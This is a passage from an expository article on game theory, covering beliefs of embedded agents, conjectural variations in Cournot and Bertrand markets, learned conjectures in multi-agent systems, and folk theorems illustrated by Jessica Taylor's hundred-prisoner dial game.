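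It also requires two conditions. First, the agent must assign positive probability to every possible history, so that it can make a prediction about any action. The second condition, called a grain of truth, is much harder to satisfy. The agent must assign every history at least some fixed fraction of its true probability. This holds if its hypotheses include the true universe with positive weight. But the true universe contains the agents themselves, and their policies depend on their beliefs. Adding agent 1's policy to agent 2's hypotheses changes agent 2's beliefs and may change its policy, and agent 1's hypotheses may not include the new policy. The condition holds in the example above because the pool contains the policies that the agents end up following. For agents that consider all computable universes, Meulemans and colleagues prove that suitable sets of hypotheses exist. The proof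 gives a mathematical construction, not a training method, and uses idealised predictors that can reason about programs that consult the same predictor.

### Beliefs about actions never taken

The requirement that beliefs agree with the course of play applies only to what actually happens. Once the two agents in the example have settled on cooperation, neither defects again, so neither observes what a defection would lead to. Each still expects that the other would match a defection, but never tests this.

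This could lower the first agent's payoff if the second agent is replaced with an unrelated program that defects for three rounds and then cooperates whatever the first agent does. The first agent sees the same history as it would with a copy. The probability it assigns to facing a copy rises above 1/2 after the third round and stays there, so it cooperates forever and earns 2 per round, when defecting would earn 3. If its prior gave this opponent positive probability, the agent has a grain of truth, and its predictions about the actual course of play become accurate, but its prediction of what would happen if it defected stays wrong.

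An agent that believes in independence would not make this mistake. When it sees the other player cooperate, it concludes that defecting in that round would have earned it 3, because it assumes that the other's action would have been the same. It therefore learns the payoff of both actions by observing one. This helps explain another result of Kalai and Lehrer's. In repeated games with full observation, agents who best-respond to their own uncontradicted beliefs produce the same play as some Nash equilibrium, even if they are wrong about situations that never arise. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the corresponding statement fails for embedded agents, because some subjective embedded equilibria produce play that no embedded equilibrium would. However, the independent agent has not tested its assumption either, and against a true copy it would get 1 per round instead of 2.

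In more general environments, where agents must also learn what rewards their actions bring, the problem also affects standard agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is then a subjective equilibrium for some choice of beliefs. For instance, an agent may never depart from its current policy because it believes that any departure would be catastrophic. Meulemans and colleagues also describe a standard agent that learns to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it believes that the environment copies its actions. This belief is false, since the opponent is a separate agent choosing at the same time, but the agent never sees anything that contradicts it.

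They discuss exploration as a remedy, meaning that an agent sometimes tries actions it does not currently think best. Ordinary Bayesian agents already explore when they expect the information to be worth what they give up to get it, but they often explore too little to overcome a belief that an action would be catastrophic. Adapting stronger methods to embedded agents remains future work.

For similar agents, the result of such a test also depends on why the agent defects. If two copies explore using separate random numbers, one will sometimes defect while the other cooperates, and the data will favour the fixed-others rule. If they share a random seed, they will defect together, and the data will favour the copying rule. Neither result shows what the other copy would do if their common program deliberated and concluded that it should defect.

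## Two firms choosing output or price

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who was going to cooperate can react to a defection only by defecting too. A firm whose rival raises its output can react by raising or lowering its own by any amount, so a reaction rule for firms must specify the reaction as a number. Economists have used such a number since the 1920s to study markets with few sellers, and they still disagree about what it should be.

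### One market under different conjectures

Suppose two firms sell identical goods that cost nothing to produce. Each decides how many units to make without seeing the other's decision, and the price is 120 − Q, where Q is their total output. If firm 1 makes q₁ units and firm 2 makes q₂, firm 1's profit is (120 − q₁ − q₂)q₁.

In his 1838 analysis of markets like this, Antoine Augustin Cournot assumed that each firm takes its rival's output as given, which is the fixed-others rule. Arthur Bowley left the rival's reaction open in a 1924 textbook quoted in Hollway's *Conjectural Variations with Fewer Apologies*. Bowley wrote that to find a firm's best output, we would need to know the rival's output as a function of the firm's own, and that this "depends on what each producer thinks the other is likely to do". Later writers called the expected reaction a conjectural variation, or a conjecture.

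Let r be the number of units by which a firm expects its rival's output to change when it makes one more unit itself. If firm 1 switches from q₁ to t, the reaction rule is

*R₁(t, s) = q₂ + r(t − q₁).*

Firm 1 then expects each extra unit to lower the price by 1 + r. It gains the price of the extra unit but loses 1 + r on each of the q₁ units it was already selling. At its best output the gain and the loss are equal:

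*120 − q₁ − q₂ = (1 + r)q₁.*

If both firms have the same conjecture and each produces q, this becomes 120 − 2q = (1 + r)q, so q = 120/(3 + r).

| Conjecture r | Expected reaction to one more unit | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rival makes one more | 30 | 60 | 1,800 |
| 0 | Rival's output stays the same | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| −1/2 | Rival makes half a unit less | 48 | 24 | 1,152 |
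| −1 | Rival makes one less | 60 | 0 | 0 |

When r is 1, each firm expects the other to match any change in output, and the two produce what a cartel would. When r is −1, each firm expects the other to offset any change, so it believes it cannot affect the price. Both then expand output as long as the price is above cost, which is zero here.

The next table gives the deviation gain for each of three profiles. A firm's output cannot fall below zero.

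| Output of each firm | Rival matches (r = 1) | Rival's output fixed (r = 0) | Rival offsets (r = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | +225 | +1,800 |
| 40 | +200 | 0 | +1,600 |
| 60 | +1,800 | +900 | 0 |

Each rule makes a different profile stable. For example, a firm that switched from the cartel output of 30 units to 45 would earn 2,025 if its rival stayed at 30, but only 1,350 if its rival also switched to 45.

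Unequal outputs can be stable too. If firm 1 makes 50 units and firm 2 makes 20, the price is 50. Neither firm then wants to change its output if firm 1's conjecture is 0 and firm 2's is 1.5. An analyst free to choose any conjectures can therefore explain almost any outcome, and needs some principle for choosing among conjectures.

### Requiring the conjecture to be correct

In 1981, Timothy Bresnahan proposed that each firm's conjecture about its rival's response should equal the slope of the rival's actual reaction function (Müller and Normann, 2005, *Conjectural Variations and Evolutionary Stability*). A reaction function gives a firm's best output for each output of the other firm. Economists call a conjecture that meets this requirement consistent. The idea resembles rational expectations, which requires people in an economic model to make forecasts that match the model's predictions.

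To apply the test here, take firm 2's condition for its best output, 120 − q₁ − q₂ = (1 + r)q₂, and solve it for q₂:

*q₂ = (120 − q₁)/(2 + r).*

When q₁ rises by one unit, q₂ changes by −1/(2 + r). Cournot's conjecture fails the test, because with r = 0 the slope is −1/2. Each firm expects no reaction from its rival, although its own reaction function has it cutting output by half a unit for every unit that the rival adds. If both firms changed their conjectures to −1/2, the slope would become −2/3. If they then adopted −2/3, it would become −3/4, and so on towards −1. A consistent conjecture must satisfy

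*r = −1/(2 + r), or (r + 1)² = 0,*

so the only solution is r = −1. Requiring correct conjectures thus takes the price all the way down to cost, even though there are only two firms.

The result is less extreme if each unit costs more to make than the one before. If making q units costs q²/2, the slope is −1/(3 + r) and the consistent conjecture is about −0.38. Each firm then makes about 33 units, compared with 30 under Cournot's assumption and 40 if price equals the cost of the last unit. Bresnahan proved that there is exactly one solution for two firms with linear demand and costs of this form.

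Requiring firms to guess each other's reactions correctly does not always single out one outcome. Laitner (1980) found that many pairs of outputs could be equilibria with accurate guesses. Bresnahan published a more general definition of consistency in 1983, and *Consistent Conjectures Equilibria* (1988) shows that every outcome satisfies it.

### Objections to consistent conjectures

As in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two firms that choose at the same time cannot react to each other. The slope of −1/2 describes how firm 2's choice would vary with the output it *expects* from firm 1, so it does not imply that firm 2 would produce less if firm 1 deviated unexpectedly. Menezes and Quiggin (2023), in *Competition in supply functions and conjectural variations*, quote a common form of this complaint, that the theory describes "dynamics" using a static model.

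Allowing time for a reaction raises another problem. Makowski (1987), in *Are 'Rational Conjectures' Rational?*, argued that the concept of rational conjectures depends on an invisible "deus ex machina" that does not optimise, and so cannot explain competition between firms that do. He also rejected the common claim that the conjecture behind price competition (r = −1 in this market) is rational for small changes.

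A consistent reaction may not be profitable. Suppose that both firms make 60 units and firm 1 switches to 61. With r = −1, firm 2's reaction function is q₂ = 120 − q₁, so firm 2 cuts its output to 59 and the price stays at zero. But if firm 1 stays at 61, firm 2 would do much better to make 29.5 units, for a profit of about 870. Choosing 59 makes sense only if firm 2 expects firm 1 to react in turn. Laitner found that in static models, if one firm accurately predicts its rival's reactions, those reactions cannot themselves come from rational calculation.

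Hollway describes a different inconsistency. If firm 1 is certain that firm 2 will always match its output, it expects a profit of (120 − 2q₁)q₁, which is highest at 30 units regardless of how much firm 2 actually makes. Firm 1 therefore never reacts to firm 2. If firm 2 believes the same about firm 1, neither reacts and both are wrong. Hollway finds this inconsistency in Bowley's analysis and the reverse in Cournot's, where each firm assumes the other will not react but both do.

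Hollway connects this to Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 analysis of a leader that commits to an output and a follower that responds to it. In this market the leader makes 60 units and the follower makes 30, for profits of 1,800 and 900. Wassily Leontief pointed out in 1936 that Cournot's firms both behave as followers and Bowley's both behave as leaders. If both firms make the leader's 60 units, the price is zero. The same difficulty arose in Chicken, where the best-reply rule treated each driver in turn as having committed first. Two leaders do worse than the two firms with r = −1/2 in the earlier table, which make 48 units each. Those firms are right about the rival's output and wrong only about how it would react, whereas each leader expects the rival to make 30 units when it actually makes 60.

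Other critics concluded that economists should keep Cournot's assumption. Daughety (1985), in *Reconsidering Cournot*, complained that no model explained where conjectures came from. He derived one from a model in which each firm reasons about the other's reasoning without end, and found that Cournot's equilibrium is consistent after all. Lindh's (1992) *The inconsistency of consistent conjectures* is subtitled "Coming back to Cournot". Dixon and Somma (2003), in *The evolution of consistent conjectures*, list Lindh, Makowski and Shapiro (1989, *Theories of oligopoly behavior*) among the strongest critics of consistency. Dixon and Somma accept these criticisms for perfectly rational players, but think conjectures can be justified another way.

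### Conjectures as a summary of repeated play

Real firms usually meet more than once, so they have time to react. Engelbert Dockner, Hamid Sabourian and Luís Cabral each studied when a repeated game produces the same outputs as a one-shot model with conjectures. Cabral considered firms that compete forever and punish any firm that deviates. Müller and Normann report his result that, for any linear market and any weight firms give to future profits, some value of r reproduces the outputs of the best equilibrium in the repeated game.

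This justifies using r as a shortcut for calculating outputs, but not as a description of how firms react. Suppose that the threat of punishment keeps each firm at 32 units. The formula q = 120/(3 + r) gives the same output when r is 0.75, but neither firm has to follow a policy of making 0.75 units more for each unit its rival adds. As Müller and Normann point out, the argument supports the outcome without explaining the conjecture. The matching value of r also depends on how much the firms care about future profits, so it may change if they become more or less patient.

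The distinction matters because economists estimate r from market data to measure how fiercely firms compete. In 1993 Stephen Martin defended conjectural models as more useful than game theory for designing such studies. Peter Reiss and Frank Wolak, quoted by Menezes and Quiggin, saw "little or no value" in using the estimates to infer how firms behave. They thought an estimate has a clear meaning only in a few special cases, such as monopoly, perfect competition and Cournot's equilibrium.

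### Conjectures selected by profit

Dixon and Somma asked which conjectures would survive if profitable ones spread. In their model, many firms meet in random pairs. Each firm's fixed conjecture determines its reaction function, and the two outputs settle where the reaction functions cross. Conjectures that earn higher profits become more common, perhaps because other firms imitate them or unprofitable firms go bankrupt.

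In the market with no costs, a firm with one of two conjectures would earn these profits:

| | Rival's conjecture is 0 | Rival's conjecture is −1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Own conjecture is 0** | 1,600 | 900 |
| **Own conjecture is −1/2** | 1,800 | 1,152 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the conjecture −1/2 is defection. A firm with the lower conjecture produces more, and its rival, following its own reaction function, produces less.

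Dixon and Somma show that the most profitable conjecture against a rival with conjecture r is −1/(2 + r), which is also the slope of that rival's reaction function. A conjecture is therefore the best reply to itself exactly when it is consistent. If unit costs rise with output, the consistent conjecture is the only evolutionarily stable one: once nearly all firms hold the consistent conjecture, no rare alternative can spread. They also find that when firms choose from a finite list of conjectures, only values close to the consistent one survive, provided the values on the list are closely enough spaced.

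The argument fails in the market with no costs. When a firm has r = −1, the price always ends up at zero, so neither it nor its rival earns anything. If a few firms with r = 0 entered a population of such firms, they would earn nothing in most meetings but 1,600 whenever they met each other, so they would spread. Dixon and Somma prove that no conjecture is evolutionarily stable in this case. Müller and Normann found that stability returns if buyers regard the two goods as even slightly different, and that the result also holds when firms choose prices. Alex Possajennikov later extended it to a large class of two-player games.

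These models explain how firms could come to hold consistent conjectures without working them out, but they do not answer the objection about timing. A negative conjecture raises a firm's profit only if the rival adjusts to it. Against a rival that keeps making 40 units, a firm with r = −1/2 would make about 53 units and earn 1,422, less than the 1,600 it would earn with r = 0. Müller and Normann also conclude that if evolution leaves only one conjecture in each market, empirical economists cannot use r as a free measure of how competitive an industry is.

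### Holding output fixed or holding price fixed

In 1883 Joseph Bertrand criticised Cournot and proposed a model in which firms choose prices. Buyers go to the cheaper firm, which makes as many units as they want. Both models use the fixed-others rule, but Cournot's holds the rival's output fixed and Bertrand's holds the rival's price fixed.

In Cournot's equilibrium, each firm sells 40 units at a price of 40 and earns 1,600. If firm 1 makes one more unit while firm 2's output stays at 40, the price falls to 39 and firm 1 earns 1,599. If firm 1 instead lowers its price to 39 while firm 2's price stays at 40, every buyer goes to firm 1, which sells 81 units and earns 3,159. The profile is therefore stable only if the rival is assumed to hold its output fixed, not its price. Under Bertrand's assumption that the rival's price is fixed, undercutting is profitable at any price above cost, which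 is zero here, so in equilibrium both firms charge zero and earn nothing.

The economist David Friedman, in *A Problem with Nash Equilibrium*, argues that this is a defect in Nash equilibrium. If one firm sells more, the others cannot all keep selling the same quantity at the same price, so the analyst has to decide which of the two to hold fixed. Friedman sees no theoretical basis for that decision and concludes that Nash equilibrium is not clearly defined until someone chooses, essentially arbitrarily, what counts as a strategy.

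One reply is that the facts of the market can determine what counts as a strategy. Kreps and Scheinkman, in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, analysed a two-stage game. The firms first build capacity, which limits how much they can make. Each then sees the other's capacity, and both set prices at the same time.

Suppose that capacity costs almost nothing and that each firm builds enough for 40 units. Both charge 40 and sell everything they can make, so neither would gain by undercutting. A firm that raised its price to p would sell only the 80 − p units that buyers still wanted after its rival sold out. Its revenue, p(80 − p), is highest when p is 40. If its rival had capacity for 40 units, a firm with capacity for 60 would still expect revenue of only 1,600, and a firm with capacity for 30 would get 1,500. Kreps and Scheinkman prove that Cournot's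 outcome is the only equilibrium outcome under mild assumptions about demand. Price competition therefore leads to Bertrand's result only if firms can produce after they learn how much buyers want.

Kreps and Scheinkman call it "witless" to argue in the abstract about whether Cournot or Bertrand was right, because the answer depends on what firms decide and when they learn of each other's decisions. Their result also depends on an assumption about which buyers get the cheaper units. Dixon's *Strategic Investment with Consistent Conjectures* similarly links Cournot's outcome to production that is hard to adjust, and Bertrand's to production that is perfectly flexible. Friedman's objection still applies when an analyst does not know these details.

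Menezes and Quiggin connect the choice between output and price to conjectures. In their model, a firm's policy is a supply function, α + βp, which gives the quantity it will sell at each price p. The slope β is a feature of the market. The firm chooses α, and its rival treats α as fixed. If β is zero, the rival treats the firm's output as fixed, as in Cournot's model. As β grows without limit, the model approaches Bertrand's.

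Values in between correspond to conjectures between 0 and −1. For example, two firms with r = −1/2 each make 48 units at a price of 24. The supply function 24 + p gives the same result. If firm 1 makes one more unit, the price falls by 1/2, and firm 2, following its supply function, makes half a unit less. In this market, β = −r/(1 + r). Menezes and Quiggin conclude that an equilibrium with conjectures is also a Nash equilibrium in supply functions.

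This answers the timing objection if firms actually commit to supply functions, because firm 2's output can then respond to price while its policy stays fixed. The equivalence is less natural for collusive conjectures. With r = 1 the slope would be −1/2, so a firm would have to offer more units as the price fell, whereas Menezes and Quiggin consider only slopes of zero or more.

They also note that α need not describe how a firm thinks about its own decision. A manager may think of the decision as setting a price while the rival firm treats that manager's output as fixed. To apply the fixed-others rule, an analyst needs to know what each firm believes the *other* is committed to. Asking managers what they themselves decide would not reveal this.

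Supply functions also provide an argument for consistent conjectures. Suppose firms must commit to a supply function before they know how strong demand will be. With linear demand and costs that rise as in the earlier example, only one supply function is the best reply to itself at every level of demand. Its slope is about 0.62, which corresponds to the consistent conjecture, r = −0.38. Evidence from the British electricity market is less favourable. Catherine Wolfram found in 1999 that generators there charged lower markups than simulations using this kind of model had predicted. Menezes and Quiggin interpret her finding as a rejection of consistent conjectures in that market, and mention that generators may have kept prices down to deter new competitors.

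Consistency has another attraction: it can remove the dependence on how the analyst describes the firms' choices. Suppose that the two goods differ, so that each firm's price is 120 minus its own output minus 0.8 times its rival's output, and that production is again free. Müller and Normann's formulas give these results:

| Assumption about the rival | Firms choose outputs | Firms choose prices |
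|---|---|---|
| Its choice stays fixed | Price 42.9, profit 1,837 | Price 20, profit 1,111 |
| It reacts as the consistent conjecture predicts | Price 30, profit 1,500 | Price 30, profit 1,500 |

The consistent conjecture is −0.5 for outputs and +0.5 for prices. Both values describe the same behaviour, since a rival that cuts its output when a firm expands also raises its price when the firm raises its own. The fixed-others rule gives two answers because "no change in output" and "no change in price" are different predictions about the rival.

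### Conjectures in learning systems

Computer scientists have used conjectures to design agents that know little about each other. Michael Wellman and others developed the conjectural equilibrium, in which each agent has a belief about the result of each action it could take. Each agent must take the action it believes is best, and its belief about the result of that action must be correct, but it may be wrong about every other action.

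*Linearly Coupled Communication Games* (Su and van der Schaar, 2009) applied this idea to users who send data through a shared server. In one version, each user's payoff is its sending rate multiplied by the server's spare capacity, because less spare capacity means longer delays. With two users and a capacity of 120, the payoffs are the same as the profits in the market with no costs. In Nash equilibrium each user sends 40 units and gets 1,600, although each would get 1,800 if both sent 30.

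Su and van der Schaar give each user a belief that sending one more unit would reduce spare capacity by λ units, which corresponds to r = λ − 1. They prove that any combination of rates that gives every user a positive payoff is a conjectural equilibrium for some choice of these beliefs. A designer can therefore pick an efficient outcome and give users the beliefs that support it, which here means setting λ to 2. In each round, users observe the spare capacity and choose the rate that seems best. Starting from 50 and 20 units, they move to 37.5 and 22.5, then to 33.75 and 26.25, and eventually to 30 each, without exchanging messages.

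But the users never learn λ, and λ = 2 is wrong. If one user permanently sent one more unit, the other would end up sending a third of a unit less, not one unit more. A user that knew this could send 60 units, and the other would gradually cut back to 20. The first would then get 2,400 and the other 800. The outcome stays efficient only while every user keeps the belief the designer gave it.

Morri, Le Cadre and Brotcorne (2025), in *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games*, instead have agents learn their conjectures from data. Several leaders act at the same time, and a follower responds after seeing their actions. The algorithm, COSTAL, first draws random actions for the players and records noisy observations of how each of the others would best respond. Each leader uses these data to fit a straight line, polynomial or neural network that predicts the others' actions from its own. The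 leaders then adjust their actions step by step to increase their predicted payoffs. Under standard technical conditions, their actions converge to a local equilibrium given the learned conjectures.

Morri and colleagues tested the algorithm on a two-player game from a 2009 paper by Geert Jan Olsder. The payoffs have the same form as the profits of two firms that set prices. The approximate payoffs under different solutions are:

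| Solution | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 20,000 | 7,000 |
| Player 1 leads, player 2 follows | 21,000 | 11,000 |
| Consistent conjectures | 32,000 | 19,000 |
| Highest total payoff | 38,000 | 57,000 |

Both players do much better with consistent conjectures than in Nash equilibrium. Morri and colleagues caution that calculating these conjectures requires detailed knowledge of the other player's payoffs. COSTAL does not need that knowledge during play, and the conjectures it learned also gave both players higher payoffs than Nash equilibrium.

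This success depends on the game. In Olsder's game, each player's best response to a higher number is to choose a higher number too, so both learn that raising their own number will raise the other's, and both gain by acting on this. In the output market, the best response to a higher output is a lower one. Each firm would learn from the training data that when it makes q units, its rival makes 60 − q/2. Each would therefore make 60 units and expect its rival to make 30. The price would be zero, and each firm would earn nothing instead of the 1,600 it would earn in Nash equilibrium. The training data correctly describe how a firm responds to an output it has observed, but when the two firms choose at the same time, neither is responding to the other.

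## A repeated game with a very bad equilibrium

In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round, and each can respond to what the others did earlier. The game played in each round is called the stage game. A policy covers every possible history of earlier rounds, so it can include a punishment for anyone who deviates, and the fixed-others rule keeps that punishment in place.

Jessica Taylor's 2023 post "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems" shows how bad the result can be. A hundred prisoners each have a dial they can set from 30 to 100. In every round, the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the hundred dials. Each prisoner's payoff is minus the temperature, so they would all like every dial to be at 30.

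In a single round, turning one dial from 99 to 30 lowers the temperature by 0.69 degrees, whatever the other 99 players do. A setting of 30 is therefore always the best response, and the only Nash equilibrium of the stage game has every dial at 30.

In the repeated game, Taylor gives each round a prescribed setting, which starts at 99. If anyone sets a dial below the prescribed setting, the prescribed setting for the next round is 100. Otherwise it is 99. Every player's policy is to follow the prescribed setting.

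### What one player gets by deviating

The table shows the temperature when one player deviates. In the first three rows the other 99 players follow their policies. In the last row they keep setting 99 whatever happens.

| What the player does | Round 1 | Round 2 | Each later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the prescribed setting | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Sets 30 once, then follows | 98.31 | 100 | 99 |
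| Sets 30 forever | 98.31 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Sets 30 forever, others' actions fixed at 99 | 98.31 | 98.31 | 98.31 |

Only the other players' policies are fixed, and under those policies they set 100 after a deviation. If their actions were fixed too, deviating would gain 0.69 degrees in every round. Instead, a player who holds out at 30 is 0.69 degrees better off in the first round and 0.3 degrees worse off in each later one, so by the fourth round it has lost more than it gained. A player who deviates once and then returns gains 0.69 degrees and loses 1. If the players care enough about later rounds, everyone following the prescribed setting is a Nash equilibrium.

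The players' policies now specify how they react to a deviation, so the analyst no longer has to assume a reaction. An observer would still see only dials set to 99, as they would if every player chose 99 unconditionally. But in that case, a player would gain by deviating.

### The folk theorem

Taylor's example is an instance of the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, well before anyone published it. By this theorem, almost any outcome of a repeated game can be a Nash equilibrium if the players are patient enough and each gets more than it could guarantee itself against the worst the others can do.

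The formal version needs two definitions. Let gᵢ(a) be player i's payoff in one round when the players choose the actions a. Player i's minimax value is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as it can:

*mᵢ = min over a₋ᵢ of max over aᵢ of gᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)*

With the dials, the worst the others can do is to set 100, and the best response is 30, so the minimax value is −99.3. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. A player's average payoff is then (1 − δ) Σ δᵗ⁻¹ gᵢ(a(t)), summed over all rounds t. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, state the theorem in essentially this form:

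*Take any list of payoffs (v₁, …, vₙ) that the players can produce by mixing outcomes of the stage game, with vᵢ > mᵢ for every player i. If δ is close enough to 1, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium in which each player i's average payoff is vᵢ.*

The proof constructs the policies. Everyone takes the actions that produce the chosen payoffs. If some player j deviates, the others hold j to its minimax value forever. If B is the most that j could gain in the round when it deviates, the deviation does not pay as long as

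*B ≤ (vⱼ − mⱼ) × δ/(1 − δ).*

As δ approaches 1, the right side grows without limit, so a patient enough player never deviates. The punishment may greatly reduce the payoffs of the players who impose it, but this doesn't matter for a Nash equilibrium because nobody deviates, so they never have to carry it out.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, defecting against a cooperator gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round if the other player then defects forever. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2. By the same reasoning, 99 degrees is an equilibrium when δ is at least about 0.70, and 80 degrees is one even when δ is as low as 0.025.

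James Friedman proved a narrower theorem in 1971, in which players punish a deviation by returning to an equilibrium of the stage game. That threat can sustain only outcomes that everyone prefers to that equilibrium. It can sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the dial game it would mean punishing a deviator by setting every dial to 30.

### Whether the players would carry out the punishment

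*Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"*, a post that retells Taylor's example, uses a harsher policy, in which everyone sets 100 forever after any deviation. This is a Nash equilibrium for patient players, but the threat isn't credible. Once the punishment has begun, nothing a player does can raise the others' dials further, so each player would do better by switching to 30, which lowers the temperature by 0.7 degrees per round.

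Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test in 1965. A profile is a subgame perfect equilibrium if the policies form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points that the players would never reach by following them. The reaction to a deviation must therefore be an equilibrium too. A commenter on the retelling concluded that the example fails this test because punishment cannot push a player beyond 99.3 degrees. The commenter is right about the permanent punishment, but not about Taylor's version, in which the punishment lasts one round.

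Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, use a convenient method for checking subgame perfection. With discounted payoffs like these, it is enough to show that no player, after any history, would gain by deviating for a single round and then returning to its policy. Taylor's policies create only two cases:

- If the prescribed setting is 99, switching to 30 saves 0.69 degrees now. The next round is at 100 instead of 99, which costs 1 degree with weight δ. Deviating does not pay if δ ≥ 0.69.
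- If the prescribed setting is 100, switching to 30 saves 0.7 degrees now. The next round is again at 100 instead of 99. Deviating does not pay if δ ≥ 0.7.

The profile is therefore subgame perfect whenever players weight the next round at least 0.7 times as much as the present one (δ ≥ 0.7). The punishment is credible because a player who refuses to join in prolongs it by another round. Requiring subgame perfection barely raises the minimum δ, since the profile is a Nash equilibrium only when δ is at least about 0.697.

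The test would rule out the bad outcome if everyone knew which round was the last. All players would set 30 in that round whatever had happened before, so nobody could use their last-round choice as a threat in the round before it. The same argument applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

The general theorems on subgame perfection do not settle this example alone. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that the folk theorem holds for subgame perfect equilibria in every two-player game, but they needed an extra condition for three or more players. Players who refuse to punish must expect a worse future than those who punish, which is hard to arrange when everyone's payoffs are the same. Abreu and colleagues showed that it is enough for no two players to have equivalent payoffs, but the hundred prisoners violate this condition.

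Fudenberg and Maskin give a three-player game in which the theorem fails for this reason. Each player picks one of two actions, and all get 1 if the three actions match and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions. But however the three play, even at random, at least one of them can get an expected payoff of 1/4 or more by changing its own action. If w is the lowest average payoff in any subgame perfect equilibrium, then w ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δw, so w is at least 1/4.

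With the dials, a single player has much less power. When every dial is at 100, one player alone can lower the temperature only to 99.3. Yoon (2003), in *The effective minimax value of asynchronously repeated games*, proves a folk theorem that covers players with identical payoffs. For the dials, it implies that patient players can sustain any constant temperature from 30 to just under 99.3 in a subgame perfect equilibrium.

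### If a second player joins the first

Several readers of Taylor's post found the equilibrium too brittle to take seriously. Suppose Alice sets 30 and Bob joins her in the next round. Even if the other 98 players punish them by setting 100 forever, the temperature is only 98.6, which everyone prefers to 99.

To include this in the analysis, one could allow joint deviations. A strong Nash equilibrium is a profile from which no group of players can all gain by deviating together while everyone outside the group keeps the same policy. The 99-degree profile is not a strong Nash equilibrium, because two players can both gain by deviating together. Alternatively, one could keep to single deviations but let Alice expect Bob's policy to change. If she thinks that one other player will join her permanently with probability q, and that otherwise nobody will, she expects later rounds to average 99.3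 − 0.7q degrees, which is below 99 when q is more than 3/7.

Whether Bob should join depends on what he expects Alice to do next. *Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, a follow-up post, points out that if one player never returns to the prescribed setting, the punishment keeps that setting at 100 whatever anyone else does, so all the others can switch to 30 without making things worse. Subgame perfection assumes instead that Alice will go back to her policy after deviating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard defence of such assumptions, Selten's idea of the "trembling hand", in which players treat a deviation as a slip. If Bob believes Alice slipped, he punishes for one round and the temperature returns to 99. If he takes her action as a sign of what she will do in future, he joins her. In the post, Taylor accepts that ignoring such evidence is a limitation of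 Nash equilibrium.

The follow-up post also shows how making a bad equilibrium milder can make it more robust. Suppose the prescribed setting starts at 89 and rises by one degree for each player who deviated in the previous round, up to 100. With ten permanent hold-outs, the prescribed setting is 99, so an eleventh deviation is still punished by a rise to 100. Sixteen players would have to hold out together to get the temperature below the equilibrium level of 89, whereas two are enough to get below the equilibrium level in Taylor's version.

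The result also depends on who counts as a player. Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (*Who Is Really Playing?*, 2026) study AI models that each advise many users and aim to maximise their users' total payoff. They prove a folk theorem for the models themselves, even though no model can tell which other model advised its users' opponents. If one such adviser controlled two of the dials, it could make Alice and Bob's joint deviation by itself. If two advisers controlled fifty dials each, either could keep the temperature at or below 65, so no equilibrium could be hotter.

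### If players with shared interests coordinate

Other readers objected that people who all want the same thing would find a way to get it. But wanting the same outcome is not enough when everyone moves at once, because each player may set 99 only because it expects the others to. The analysis needs some means of coordination, such as communication or a different order of moves.

Lagunoff and Matsui (1996), in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, show that the order of moves can be enough to rule out bad equilibria. In their model, only one player can change its action at a time. If all players have the same payoffs and are patient enough, every subgame perfect equilibrium leads to the best outcome.

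With the dials, the argument starts with every dial at 30. Let w be the lowest average payoff that could follow in any subgame perfect equilibrium. The player whose turn it is can leave its dial alone, which gives −30 now and at least w afterwards. Then w ≥ (1 − δ)(−30) + δw, so w ≥ −30, and no threat can make anyone leave this outcome. If one dial is still too high, its owner will therefore turn it down, and players who move earlier can count on this. The proof requires some discounting, so it does not cover players who care only about their long-run average, as Taylor's original prisoners do.

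Yoon illustrates the effect of timing with a two-player game in which the best shared payoff is 3. Patient players who move simultaneously can get stuck at an average payoff just above 2, but if they take turns, they get 3.

### Which equilibrium players would reach

The folk theorem establishes which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. Everyone setting 30 in every round is also an equilibrium of Taylor's game. To predict which equilibrium would occur, an analyst also needs an account of how the players arrive at their policies.

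One commenter on the retelling simulated such a process. Each agent used one of four policies (always set 30, always set 100, choose at random, or follow the hell policy) and was more likely to switch to whichever had earned better rewards. In all ten runs, every agent ended up at 30 within 10,000 steps. But the agents started with randomly chosen policies, so the runs do not show how long the bad equilibrium would last if every agent started in it.

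Learning to predict the other players doesn't necessarily rule out the bad outcome. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that Bayesian players in known repeated games approach a Nash equilibrium. Like Kalai and Lehrer's result, this doesn't guarantee which equilibrium they approach, and the 99-degree profile is a Nash equilibrium.

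*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) analyses a learning rule that favours some equilibria over others. Players keep their policies fixed for a period, test their beliefs about one another against what they observed, and replace beliefs that fail. They occasionally experiment by replacing a belief that passed, but less often when their payoffs are high. The worst-off player is therefore the most likely to disturb the current outcome. If all players use the same rule for how payoffs affect experimentation, then as experimentation becomes rarer, they spend nearly all their time in approximate equilibria that maximise the lowest payoff.

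This would favour temperatures close to 30 for the prisoners, although they might take a very long time to leave 99 if they rarely experimented. Wang and Wu prove that, under suitable conditions, the same kind of learning leads to collusion in a repeated version of Cournot's market, with every firm earning more than in the one-shot Nash equilibrium. Whether trained pricing systems punish rivals that deviate is a separate, empirical question.

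## Agents that can read each other's programs

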